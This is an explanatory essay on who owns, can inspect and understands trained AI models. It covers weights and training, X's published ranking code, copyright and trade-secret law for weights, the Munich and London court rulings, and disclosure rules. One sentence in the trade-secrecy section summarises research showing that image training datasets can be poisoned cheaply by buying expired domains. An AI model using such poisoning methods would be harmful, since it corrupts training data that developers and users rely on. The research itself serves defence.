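# Who Owns, Who Can Inspect and Who Understands a Trained AI Model

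## What training produces and who holds each part

A trained AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from numbers. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, chose those numbers by working through examples. Banks use these models to score loan applicants, social networks use them to order posts, and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to models that write text and software. The organisation that trains a model (its developer) usually controls it and keeps much of it secret. In public debate, "the algorithm" can mean the procedure that trains a model, the numbers that training produces, or the whole service that a customer sees. Different parties hold these things, and people can learn something different from each. Many people nevertheless assume that a developer knows what is inside the model because it controls it, and that anyone who obtained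 "the algorithm" would know too.

### From data to weights

Training starts with data, a collection of examples that often include the right answer. The training algorithm adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. The weights hold whatever the model has learned. They can't be used without an architecture, the plan that fixes which number multiplies what. The weights and architecture together make up the trained model.

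A small example shows how the parts relate. Suppose a lender wants to predict from income alone whether an applicant will repay a loan. Its model has a single weight, an income threshold, and accepts everyone who earns more than that and refuses everyone who earns less. The lender has records of four past borrowers, who earned 10, 20, 30 and 40 thousand a year. The training algorithm tries the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring incomes and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the records. The table gives the error counts for two possible repayment histories, where "yes" means the borrower repaid.

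| Threshold tried | Errors if the outcomes were no, no, yes, yes | Errors if the outcomes were no, yes, yes, yes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 35 | 1 | 2 |

With the first history the algorithm sets the threshold at 25, and with the second it sets it at 15, so one model refuses an applicant who earns 20 and the other approves the loan. The algorithm is the same in both cases. If the lender published it, a reader would learn that a threshold exists and how the lender arrives at one, but not where it lies. To find that out, the reader needs either the weight itself or the data to rerun the algorithm on. Even with the weight, the reader would need the data to learn that the threshold of 25 depends on one borrower who earned 20 and failed to repay.

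Large models have far too many weights for a procedure that tries every setting. Their training algorithms move in small steps instead. The weights start at largely random values. The algorithm runs an example through the model, computes a loss (a number for how far the output is from the right answer), and works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

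new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

A simple example is a model with one weight, which it multiplies by its input. The weight starts at 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The output is 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.6 and the output to 5.2. A second step brings the weight to 2.92 and the output to 5.84. The weight approaches 3 without anyone specifying that value, because each step moves it in the direction that reduces the error.

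A language model goes through the same loop with text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is small when the actual next token had a high probability. Microsoft AI (2026) used 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, academic papers, news and other text in the main training stage of its model MAI-Thinking-1. After this stage, developers usually train a model further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts.

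The lender's number 25 is easy to interpret because it is an income, but no one can read such a meaning off a single weight among billions. The model multiplies the weight by an intermediate value and adds the result to thousands of others, and the same weight may contribute to an answer about cookery and an answer about contract law. The model contains no line that reads "refuse below 25". Whoever holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model and record every multiplication, which is much more than an outsider can do. But a printout of the weights would not settle whether the model treats two groups of applicants differently. Finding that out requires tests or research into the model's internal workings.

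Repeating the training does not easily solve the problem either. Anyone with the lender's four records can get 25 again in a minute. Reproducing a large model exactly would require all of its data, the same random starting values, the same order of examples and a computing budget that few organisations have, and it would only produce the same unreadable list of numbers.

### From trained model to deployed system

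People usually encounter a trained model as part of a deployed system, which includes the instructions, filters, tools and interface built around the model. The instructions are often plain text, called a system prompt, that the system places before the user's input. Filters block or remove certain inputs and outputs. Tools let the model search the web, query a database or run a program.

Elon Musk's company xAI deployed its chatbot model Grok 4 with a system prompt, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces. The prompt mentions additional tools and explains how to search the social network X. It instructs the model to direct questions about subscription prices to a web page and to reject any vulgar earlier Grok output in search results. It also includes this instruction: "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased." Such an instruction can change the model's answers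 on political subjects without changing any weights, and a person who had only the weights would not know it existed.

The lender can do the same. Suppose it adds a filter that runs before the model and rejects anyone who has moved house within the past year. The filter would reject an applicant who earns 30 and has just moved, though both versions of the model would have approved the application, so examining the threshold would not reveal the cause.

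Several organisations may contribute to one AI system. A vendor supplies a model or system to a customer, whether or not the vendor trained it, and a deployer uses the system on or for other people. For example, a hospital may buy a triage product from a software firm that built it on another company's model. Each of the three knows what it added but may know little about what the others added.

### The recommendation code of Twitter and X

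On 31 March 2023 Twitter, which Musk had bought the year before and later renamed X, published much of the source code behind its "For You" feed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes the process. For each request the system gathers roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts that the user follows. Trained models then estimate how likely this particular user is to like, answer or otherwise react to each post. A formula multiplies each probability by a coefficient and adds up the results, and posts with higher totals rank higher. (X and the press call the coefficients "weights" too. Staff choose them, and there are few of them. They are separate from the weights that training sets inside the models.)

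The release contained most of the code, but Igor Brigadir's guide to it, *awesome-twitter-algo*, lists large gaps: the data, the parameters and configurations, the trust and safety components and the advertising components. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (mjtsai, 2023) quotes Twitter's own statement, which cited safety and privacy for the decision "not to release training data or model weights".

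Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained the consequence in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Models learn how to rank posts from records of what users did, so the ranking is not specified in the code. Twitter published code for training such models and suggested that people try it on simulated data. Outsiders could not run the real models, so they could not use the code to find out why a given post reached a given user, or why the feed amplified one kind of content over another. Narayanan adds a general rule that fits the lender's case: two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. A former Twitter executive went further, telling Fortune (2023) that opening the algorithm would require opening the training set, which Twitter could not do.

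Readers did learn something from the publication, so the executive's view goes a little too far. They learned that the system multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by two to four. They also got the formula's coefficients, which Twitter had to publish separately because it stored them outside the code so it could change them often. Publication can expose decisions like these, which people at the company made and wrote down, but it reveals much less about preferences that a model learned from data.

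*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records Musk's promise that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that substantial improvements would appear in the public code. According to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026), the company never updated that code, though Narayanan saw one revision of the coefficients soon after the release. X published code again in January 2026, this time for a rebuilt system whose architecture derives from xAI's Grok-1 language model. PPC Land quotes Musk promising a new release every four weeks.

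The January code revealed less than earlier versions. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that it lacked the training data, the final model and, apparently, the coefficients. In it, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at the institute, argues that political preferences once visible in the code were now contained in the trained model. He says the model has learned that anger holds attention, and so favours populist and right-wing posts without any programmer writing a rule. This is plausible, since the model learns from likes, replies and reposts, but it is an inference that nobody could have confirmed or refuted from the January code.

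In May, X (2026) added a small pre-trained version of Phoenix, its ranking model, so that outsiders could run the whole process. The file that introduces the code describes a system with no hand-engineered features and few remaining rules of thumb, in which the model does "all the heavy lifting". The file also gives the scoring formula but leaves out its numbers.

On 13 August 2026, X published the values it assigns to predicted user actions, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a predicted like counts 0.5, a reply 5, a share by copied link 20 and a report −234. The release also included several hand-written rules. One multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow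 by 0.75, and another can lift new posts from small accounts to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. X also published the code that trains Phoenix, with synthetic data and reduced configurations for experiments.

Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X corrected them the next day: the formula multiplies each coefficient by a predicted probability, and on average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The correction shows how much still depends on the model. Suppose Phoenix gives a post a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.01 per cent chance of a report. Leaving other reactions aside, the score is

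0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.0766

If a retrained Phoenix put the chance of a report at 0.05 per cent and changed nothing else, the score would fall to −0.017 and the post would drop in the ranking. The published coefficients would stay the same. The probabilities come from the weights of the live model, which X withheld, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code. The guide's list of omissions also includes the advertising auction, the prompts of Grox (the system that classifies content) and several cutoffs for the safety filters.

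Releases have continued, and people read them. In early December, Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the coefficient for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The coefficient for a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so a predicted "not interested" now offsets about 79 predicted likes, down from 86 in August. Mick treats the change as a heavier penalty, but it is lighter relative to likes. Anyone can check a change of this kind, which is an improvement over 2023. Mick also found that one switch for a new rule was missing from the public code, and could not tell whether the rule was live.

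It is also unclear whether the service runs the published code at all. Musk promised in July to let outside reviewers check this, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported; without such a check, readers have to take the company's word. Some of what people most want to know about the feed has come from an experiment on users, which did not depend on reading the code. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises this study of nearly 5,000 X users, which suggests that switching on the "For You" feed may move political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the effect persists after users switch back.

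### Who holds each part

X is unusual because one company trains the model, runs the service and applies it to users. Elsewhere, the parts are split among several parties. The table shows the common arrangement and adds the regulator and the evaluator, a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews evidence about it. "Logs" are the inputs and outputs that a running system stores. "Records of use" show what people then did with an output, for instance which applicants a lender refused. Contracts and laws vary, and having a legal right to a part is different from having a copy of it.

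| Part | Developer | Vendor, if separate | Deployer | Evaluator | Regulator | Person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Holds it | Published outline | Published outline | Outline, or more by agreement | Can ask, where the law allows | Published outline |
| Code | Holds the training code | Holds the code of its own product | Holds the code that links the system to its own | Some, by agreement | Can ask, where the law allows | Only what is public |
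| Training data | Holds most of it | Data it added | Data it supplied | Seldom, or samples | Can ask, where the law allows | At most, data about themselves |
| Weights | Holds them | A copy, if it hosts the model | Only if it runs the model itself | Seldom | Seldom | Only if anyone may download them |
| Logs | Holds them if it runs the service | Holds them if it runs the service | Those of its own account | Those of its own tests | Can ask, where the law allows | Their own exchanges, at most |
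| Records of use | Seldom | Seldom | Holds them | If the deployer cooperates | Can ask, where the law allows | The decision in their own case |

Even at X, outsiders see more than usual only where the company allows it. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that unnamed researchers saw the August code before the public did. Some users in a trial can download a summary of the labels that may have limited the reach of their posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to explain the main parameters of a recommender system in plain language and to give reasons when they reduce a post's visibility. According to the blog onyxdigital, however, these duties do not cover prompts, model weights or source code.

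When a lender rents its scoring model from a vendor, the developer has the weights and most of the data but never learns which refusals were mistakes. The lender has its applicants' files but not the weights, and the applicant has only a letter. Giving one party all of these parts would help, but that party could still not learn everything about the system by inspecting it. When Twitter doubled or quadrupled the scores of paying subscribers, nobody could tell from the code how much further their posts would travel, since that depended on how users and the models reacted to one another. Narayanan wrote that only Twitter could know, and only if it had run the experiment. If even a party that holds every part has to experiment on its own system, it is unclear which of the developer, the lender and the applicant can know what the scoring model has learned.

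## What it means to own a trained model

The developer has a stronger legal claim to the scoring model than the lender or the applicant, and that claim does not depend on how much the developer knows about the model.

Owning a trained model means holding a set of rights over it. The four that matter are the rights to use it, to license it (let others use it on agreed terms), to exclude everyone else, and to decide whether to disclose what is in it. Different parties can hold different rights. A bank that licenses a scoring model from a vendor may use it, but usually may not pass it on or publish its weights.

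Possession means having a copy of the model's weights. Practical control means being able to decide who runs the model, how it changes and when it stops. A cloud company that stores a developer's weights possesses them without owning them, as does someone who steals them. A developer that has published its weights may still own rights in them, but it cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers.

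Developers own a trained model through a combination of patents, copyright, trade secrecy and contract, each of which covers a different part. The law has no single title to a model like the title to a house.

### What each branch of law protects

A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention, normally for 20 years from filing. In return, the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and patent offices usually publish that description after 18 months. Google, for example, holds a US patent on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and anyone can read it. The patent describes a design and doesn't show what a particular Google model has learned.

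Many training methods do not qualify for a patent. European law excludes mathematical methods as such, so an applicant has to tie the method to a technical purpose. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025) that merely applying established machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. Developers may therefore prefer to keep a useful training method secret.

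Copyright arises automatically and requires no publication. It covers the code that programmers write to train and run a model but not the method behind the code, so a competitor may write its own program for the same procedure.

Whether copyright also covers weights is in dispute. US copyright law requires a human author. In *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, Mills (2026) reports that the US Copyright Office refuses to register purely AI-generated works, and that the Supreme Court left this position in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. That case concerned a picture, but the reasoning also casts doubt on copyright in weights, because people don't choose their values directly. In the lender's model, the number 25 came from the records and procedure that people chose.

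Those who favour protection answer that developers make many creative choices about data, architecture and training settings. They also point to compiled software, which copyright covers even though a compiler generates the machine instructions from the programmer's text. The comparison is weak because weights, unlike compiled software, are not a translation of anything a person wrote. British law offers an easier route. Its 1988 copyright Act protects some computer-generated works and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. The European Union has a separate right for databases, but it fits weights poorly because it protects collections of items that a user can look up one by one, and a single weight means nothing alone.

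Developers have relied on copyright anyway. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA on restricted terms, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta then sent copyright takedown notices to sites that helped people obtain the files. A site can comply with such a notice without any court deciding whether the claimed right exists.

Trade secrecy fits weights much better. Under the EU's 2016 directive, information qualifies if it meets three conditions: people in the relevant field do not generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. US federal law is similar. Neither asks who the author was, so it makes no difference that a machine set the numbers. Protection has no fixed term and lasts as long as the secret does. (Whether the public interest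 justifies so much secrecy is a separate question.)

The right only forbids improper ways of getting the information, such as theft or breach of confidence. Anyone who finds the same thing independently may use it, and so may anyone who works it out by studying a product they lawfully have, unless they have agreed not to. Suppose the lender keeps its threshold, which is the entire model, secret but offers an online eligibility check. A rival who knows that the threshold is a whole number of thousands between 1 and 100 can find it without seeing the file, by asking about an income in the middle of the range, discarding half the possibilities and repeating. Seven enquiries are always enough, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 cases.

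Contracts can fill some of these gaps. A vendor can forbid its customers from reverse engineering a model, publishing tests of it or training a competing model on its outputs, even where no other law would stop them. But a contract generally binds only the parties to it. If a customer breaks the terms and gives what it obtained to a third party, the vendor can sue the customer for breach of contract but needs some other legal basis to sue the third party.

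### Four hard cases

A person who downloads an open-weight model has a copy and nearly complete practical control over it, but what they may lawfully do with it depends on the licence. Meta's licence for its later Llama models requires a company to seek separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Meta can enforce that condition against anyone who copies the weights if copyright covers them. Otherwise, the condition is only a contract term, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to it. Meta can't rely on trade secrecy for the weights because it published them, although the training data and code may remain secret. Although the downloader owns the least, they can examine the model far more closely than a paying customer can examine a closed one.

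**A model fine-tuned on a vendor's platform.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on a customer's own data. A common method leaves the vendor's weights as they are and trains a small set of additional numbers. For a table of weights W, the customized model uses

W + B × A

where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. The customer's data shaped only those, and they are useless without W.

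Vendors' terms commonly promise that no other customer will use the customized model. So the customer owns its data and has an exclusive right to use the model, while the vendor holds both sets of numbers and owns the larger one, the base model. Neither can exploit the customized model alone, because the vendor would breach the contract by selling it to others and the customer cannot take it elsewhere. If the vendor retires the base model, the customer still has its exclusive right, but the customized model no longer runs. An ownership clause prevents this only if the contract also requires the vendor to keep the base model available or hand it over.

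**A copy made from another model's outputs.** A developer can send a rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. The new model may behave much like the original, but it has different weights and perhaps a different architecture, so no file has been copied. Copyright in the answers is doubtful in the United States, for the reason Mills reports. Trade secret law allows people to study a product they may lawfully use. However, a US appeals court held in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) that using a bot to collect public insurance quotes in bulk could count as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, and the original developer could argue that mass querying is similar. Its more obvious claim is under its terms of service, against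 whoever opened the accounts, if it can find and sue them. Distillation also requires little understanding, because the copier can reproduce the original model's behaviour without learning how either model produces it.

Public funding does not by itself make the public a model's owner. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep patents on inventions they make with federal funds, while the government gets a licence to use those inventions. Ownership of software and data depends on the terms of the particular grant or contract, and weights probably fall under those terms if they fall under any. Two models with the same public funding can therefore have different owners. Switzerland's federal universities and national supercomputing centre released the weights of their language model Apertus under a permissive licence in 2025. A funder that wants the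 same result needs to ask for the weights, data and code before training begins, because a right to "the results" may leave all three in dispute.

### What two courts found in the weights

A developer's rights can also conflict with other people's rights in the training data. In two rulings one week apart in November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that a model's weights contained copies of nine songs it had trained on, while the High Court in London found that another model's weights did not contain copies of Getty's photographs.

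*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025) is the Munich judgment in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued over lyrics including "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data of its models 4 and 4o. With web search turned off, GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. It returned recognisable lyrics, though with changes and errors.

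OpenAI argued that the model stores no texts. It said the weights reflect patterns learned from the whole training set, and the user's prompt determines the output. To show that a user can get almost any output, it presented a riddle in thirteen parts. One part asked for another word for "without breath", and another for six times six. The combined answers gave lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges thought this example helped GEMA. They reasoned that the riddle gave the model the words piece by piece, whereas GEMA's prompts gave little more than a title, so the lyrics must have come from somewhere other than the prompts.

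They also ruled out chance, because the texts were too long and complex. Suppose, for illustration, that a lyric has 200 tokens, and that a model which has learned only how German songs usually go gives each correct token a probability of one half. The chance of producing the whole text is then 0.5 to the power of 200, or about 6 in 10 to the power of 61. If the model gives each correct token 99 per cent, the chance is about 13 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 82 per cent. GEMA claimed that the probabilities for memorised text were often close to 100 per cent, and blamed the errors on the random element that the chatbot adds when it picks tokens. OpenAI denied that any such separate step followed the model.

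German law counts any physical fixation of a work as a copy if it can make the work perceptible, even indirectly with the help of a device. The court held that the weights contained copies under this definition. It compared them to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound but is still a copy, and to a type of JPEG image that scatters its information across the file. GEMA did not have to identify which weights held a song. The judges noted that scientists do not yet fully understand what each layer of such a network does, and left open how memorisation works. It made no difference whether the model was said to store, copy or reflect the lyrics, as long as they could be reproduced.

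The EU has a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information. The Munich Regional Court applied it to copies made while assembling training data, but not to those that arose in training (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, to account for its revenue from doing so, and to pay damages.

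German scholars disagree about the ruling. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that parameters do not represent any particular work. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court stretched "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. Peukert's objection has some merit, since the same weights also produce recipes and contracts, which an MP3 file does not. But the objection doesn't explain where the words came from. With search off and only a title in the prompt, the weights are the only plausible source.

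In the London case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. By trial, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and it dropped its claims about training and outputs. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* adds that Stability had blocked the prompts that the outputs claim relied on. This left a claim about importing and distributing an "infringing copy". According to Adde (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy when they arrived in Britain because Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made them there.

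Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of this. She held that an "article" in the Act can be intangible, and Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that she treated offering the weights for download in the UK, and their actual download there, as importation. The claim failed because the weights did not count as an infringing "copy". Exposure to Getty's pictures had altered them, but in a passage that Wiggin (2025) quotes, she found that "they do not store an infringing copy" and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

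The two rulings contradict each other less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA proved that particular texts were in the training data and appeared in the model's output. Getty instead argued that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) summarises in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, so the London judge had no memorised photograph to consider. The Munich judges accepted that a model may take in bare information, such as syntax and common terms, without infringing anything. Both courts allowed models to learn patterns and asked whether the weights contained the works themselves. If a claimant in London showed that a short, simple prompt reliably reproduced one of its photographs, the reasoning in *Getty* would not obviously protect the developer.

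The laws also differ. The Munich court asked whether a work is fixed in the model in any form that allows someone to perceive it, and said that a copy can exist even if retrieving it takes full access to the weights. On that reasoning, a filter that blocks lyrics in the deployed system would leave the copy in the model, whereas blocking prompts was enough to end one of Getty's claims. By the same reasoning, anyone in Germany who downloaded an open-weight model that had memorised the lyrics would also be copying them.

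Neither ruling has settled the law. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and *KI-Urteil* (2026) described the appeal as still pending on 31 July 2026. That day, the regional court whose ruling OpenAI had appealed largely found for GEMA in a case against the music generator Suno over six songs. That judgment was not final either. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages to the composers.

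In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a High Court judge in London gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December. She said the meaning of "infringing copy" was a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ, and that no court had considered it for an AI model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced a Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. In the EU, Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the bloc's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles. The adviser's opinion does not bind the judges, and liability for a chatbot's answer would not by itself establish what the model's weights contain.

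### Ownership without knowledge

If the Munich judgment stands, other people also have rights in the file OpenAI owns, and they can forbid OpenAI to use it in its current form. OpenAI told the court that it could not simply remove the songs, because removing specific content from a trained model was impossible in the current state of research. OpenAI's right to exclude others from the weights did not depend on knowing that they contained "Atemlos".

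Patent, copyright, trade secret and contract law all allow someone to hold rights in a model or its training code without understanding how the model works. A patent applicant must explain how to carry out a method, but US courts do not require an inventor to know why the invention works. Copyright in training code belongs to the programmers or their employer, whatever the code produces. A trade secret must be valuable, kept secret and protected by precautions, and a developer could meet all three conditions with a file it had never tested. A contract can transfer weights that neither side has examined. In each case the owner gains the power to exclude others, which often makes the owner the only party in a position to study the model, but does not oblige the owner to study it or ensure that the study succeeds.

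A company can also be liable for model output it did not foresee. OpenAI argued before a Munich court that the operator of a generative model does not know in advance what the model will produce for a given prompt. The court still held OpenAI responsible for the song lyrics its models produced, because the company controlled those models.

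## Trade secrecy and what developers tell the public

A developer usually decides how much to tell the public about how it trains its models. Most developers describe their products' capabilities at length but their training data in only a few sentences, and they defend the difference mainly as protection of trade secrets. This defence depends on three premises: that training details are valuable because rivals lack them, that disclosure would make them available to rivals, and that the developer's loss would outweigh the public's interest in knowing.

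### The case for withholding

xAI makes this argument in full in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), where it asks a federal court to stop California from enforcing a law on training data. The company claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets. It argues that a model's advantage depends largely on data that competitors don't use. In its example, many developers would train on court websites, but one that also found useful material on a less obvious site, or assembled non-public legal briefs, might build a better legal model. xAI argues that a rival who knew the size of its datasets could see what their own data lacked, and that one who knew its cleaning methods could see which data xAI believes helps most.

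Rivals are also better placed than anyone else to use what a developer publishes. If xAI named a data source its rivals had missed, they could acquire it without paying for the experiments that showed its value. Vague facts may also reveal more together than separately. A specialist who knew roughly how much code, video and legal text a competitor used, and why it filtered each, could avoid many costly mistakes. The loss is permanent, because competitors would still know the information even if a court later found the disclosure unlawful.

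xAI argues that consumers want to know how well a model performs, which they can learn from test results. Disclosure might even hurt them if developers spent less on finding good data because others could copy their choices.

Preventing misuse and protecting security are reasons for secrecy that would apply even to a developer with no competitors. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" in its technical report on GPT-4 (2023) for leaving out the model's size, data and training method. If a developer removes pathogen-making instructions from its training data, publishing exactly what it removed would help a malicious reader. If it published the addresses of the websites it will collect next, an attacker could plant material there. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that they could have controlled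 0.01 per cent of a popular image dataset for 60 dollars by buying expired web domains that the dataset still listed.

### Which secrets need keeping

Some of these details are much more valuable than others. xAI treats the size of its datasets as a secret, but Microsoft AI published the size for MAI-Thinking-1, 30 trillion tokens. No competitor could rebuild the model from that number. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is so widely used that a developer reveals little by naming it. A developer has more reason to keep secret the proportions in which it mixes its sources and its rules for discarding bad pages, because they come from expensive experiments and a competitor could apply them directly.

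A developer can also disclose training data without revealing it to rivals. xAI cites court orders that protect training data as evidence that the data is a trade secret, but the same orders show how a court can examine a trade secret while keeping it secret. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by book authors, one such order let the authors' lawyers and experts inspect OpenAI's training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. A court can also press a developer whose answer looks incomplete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing in another copyright case. Meta had identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and the judge found that number "rather fanciful".

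Confidential disclosure would also meet most concerns about misuse and security, provided the recipient can keep the files safe. But the public would have to rely on the court or regulator.

The claim that the loss outweighs the public's interest treats all details alike. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning what a developer pays the people who label its data, or whether it trains on its customers' conversations, but the workers and customers have an obvious interest in both. Even test results, which xAI offers consumers instead, depend on a fact about training data. Suppose a fifth of the questions in a test were also in the training data, and the model answers all of those correctly and 60 per cent of the rest. Its score is

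0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 per cent

The model would get only 60 on new questions. A developer could publish the overlap between its training data and the test questions as a single percentage, without naming any source. Yet *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed this overlap.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

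The index, which a team based largely at Stanford University started in 2023, measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large models on which they and others build products. The third edition, from December 2025, has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. A company earns one point for each indicator on which its public information is specific enough. The team asked companies to submit reports, and gathered the information itself for six of the 13 it assessed.

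Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the models o3 and o4-mini, shows how the scoring works. The first indicator covers the methods a developer uses to acquire data. OpenAI wrote that it trained on information from the public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers. The scorers gave this 0 because it left the exact methods unclear. Their sample answer names the methods a developer used, such as crawling the web and licensing data, and rules out others. OpenAI scored 1 on crawling because it named its crawler (a program that collects web pages), GPTBot, and explained how website owners can block it. That was its only point on the first 29 indicators. It scored 0 on the size of its data, although a figure rounded to one digit would have been enough.

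Developers earn points for disclosing information, whatever the facts are. One indicator covers data workers' pay and protections, and a developer gets the point even for stating that it does not know what they are.

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points in 2025, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14. Much of the rise in 2024 came about because the team began asking companies for reports, in which they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the team rewrote the indicators and scored several companies, including xAI and Alibaba, for the first time. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in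 2024 but not in 2025.

The spread of scores weakens the claim that competition forces developers to withhold information. IBM disclosed six things that no other company did, but it may have less to lose because it sells mainly to businesses and its models are not among the strongest. Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly, so comparing them gives stronger evidence. Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did except a reward scheme for people who report flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data, and it also disclosed facts that OpenAI did not. If Anthropic could publish those additional facts and keep its place in the market, OpenAI probably could too.

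Training data is one of the topics on which companies disclose least. That would be expected if rivals value these details most, but developers also have a legal motive. Naming a source gives its copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit, and Anthropic paid 1.5 billion dollars to settle one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Trade secret law was never meant to protect developers from this kind of liability. Developers that give away their weights are often secretive too. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential, averaged only 30 points.

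### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California and the European Union now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system that was released since 2022 and that Californians can use.

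The summary must address 12 topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from a ruling on the law. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which may be a range), and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted works. A developer must also state whether it bought or licensed the datasets, whether and why it cleaned them, and when it collected the data. The law contains no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

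xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the last days of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argued that the state was taking its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets. It also argued that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow because it leaves "dataset" undefined and does not specify how much detail a summary needs.

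The property claim has some precedent. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which xAI cites, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand, in order of quantity, for possible publication. A high-level summary contains much less. xAI also makes a stronger claim, that forced disclosure is automatically a seizure of property, whatever its economic effect. Bahrad Sokhansanj, who analysed the case for the think tank LawAI in January 2026, knew of nobody who had won that argument over a trade secret.

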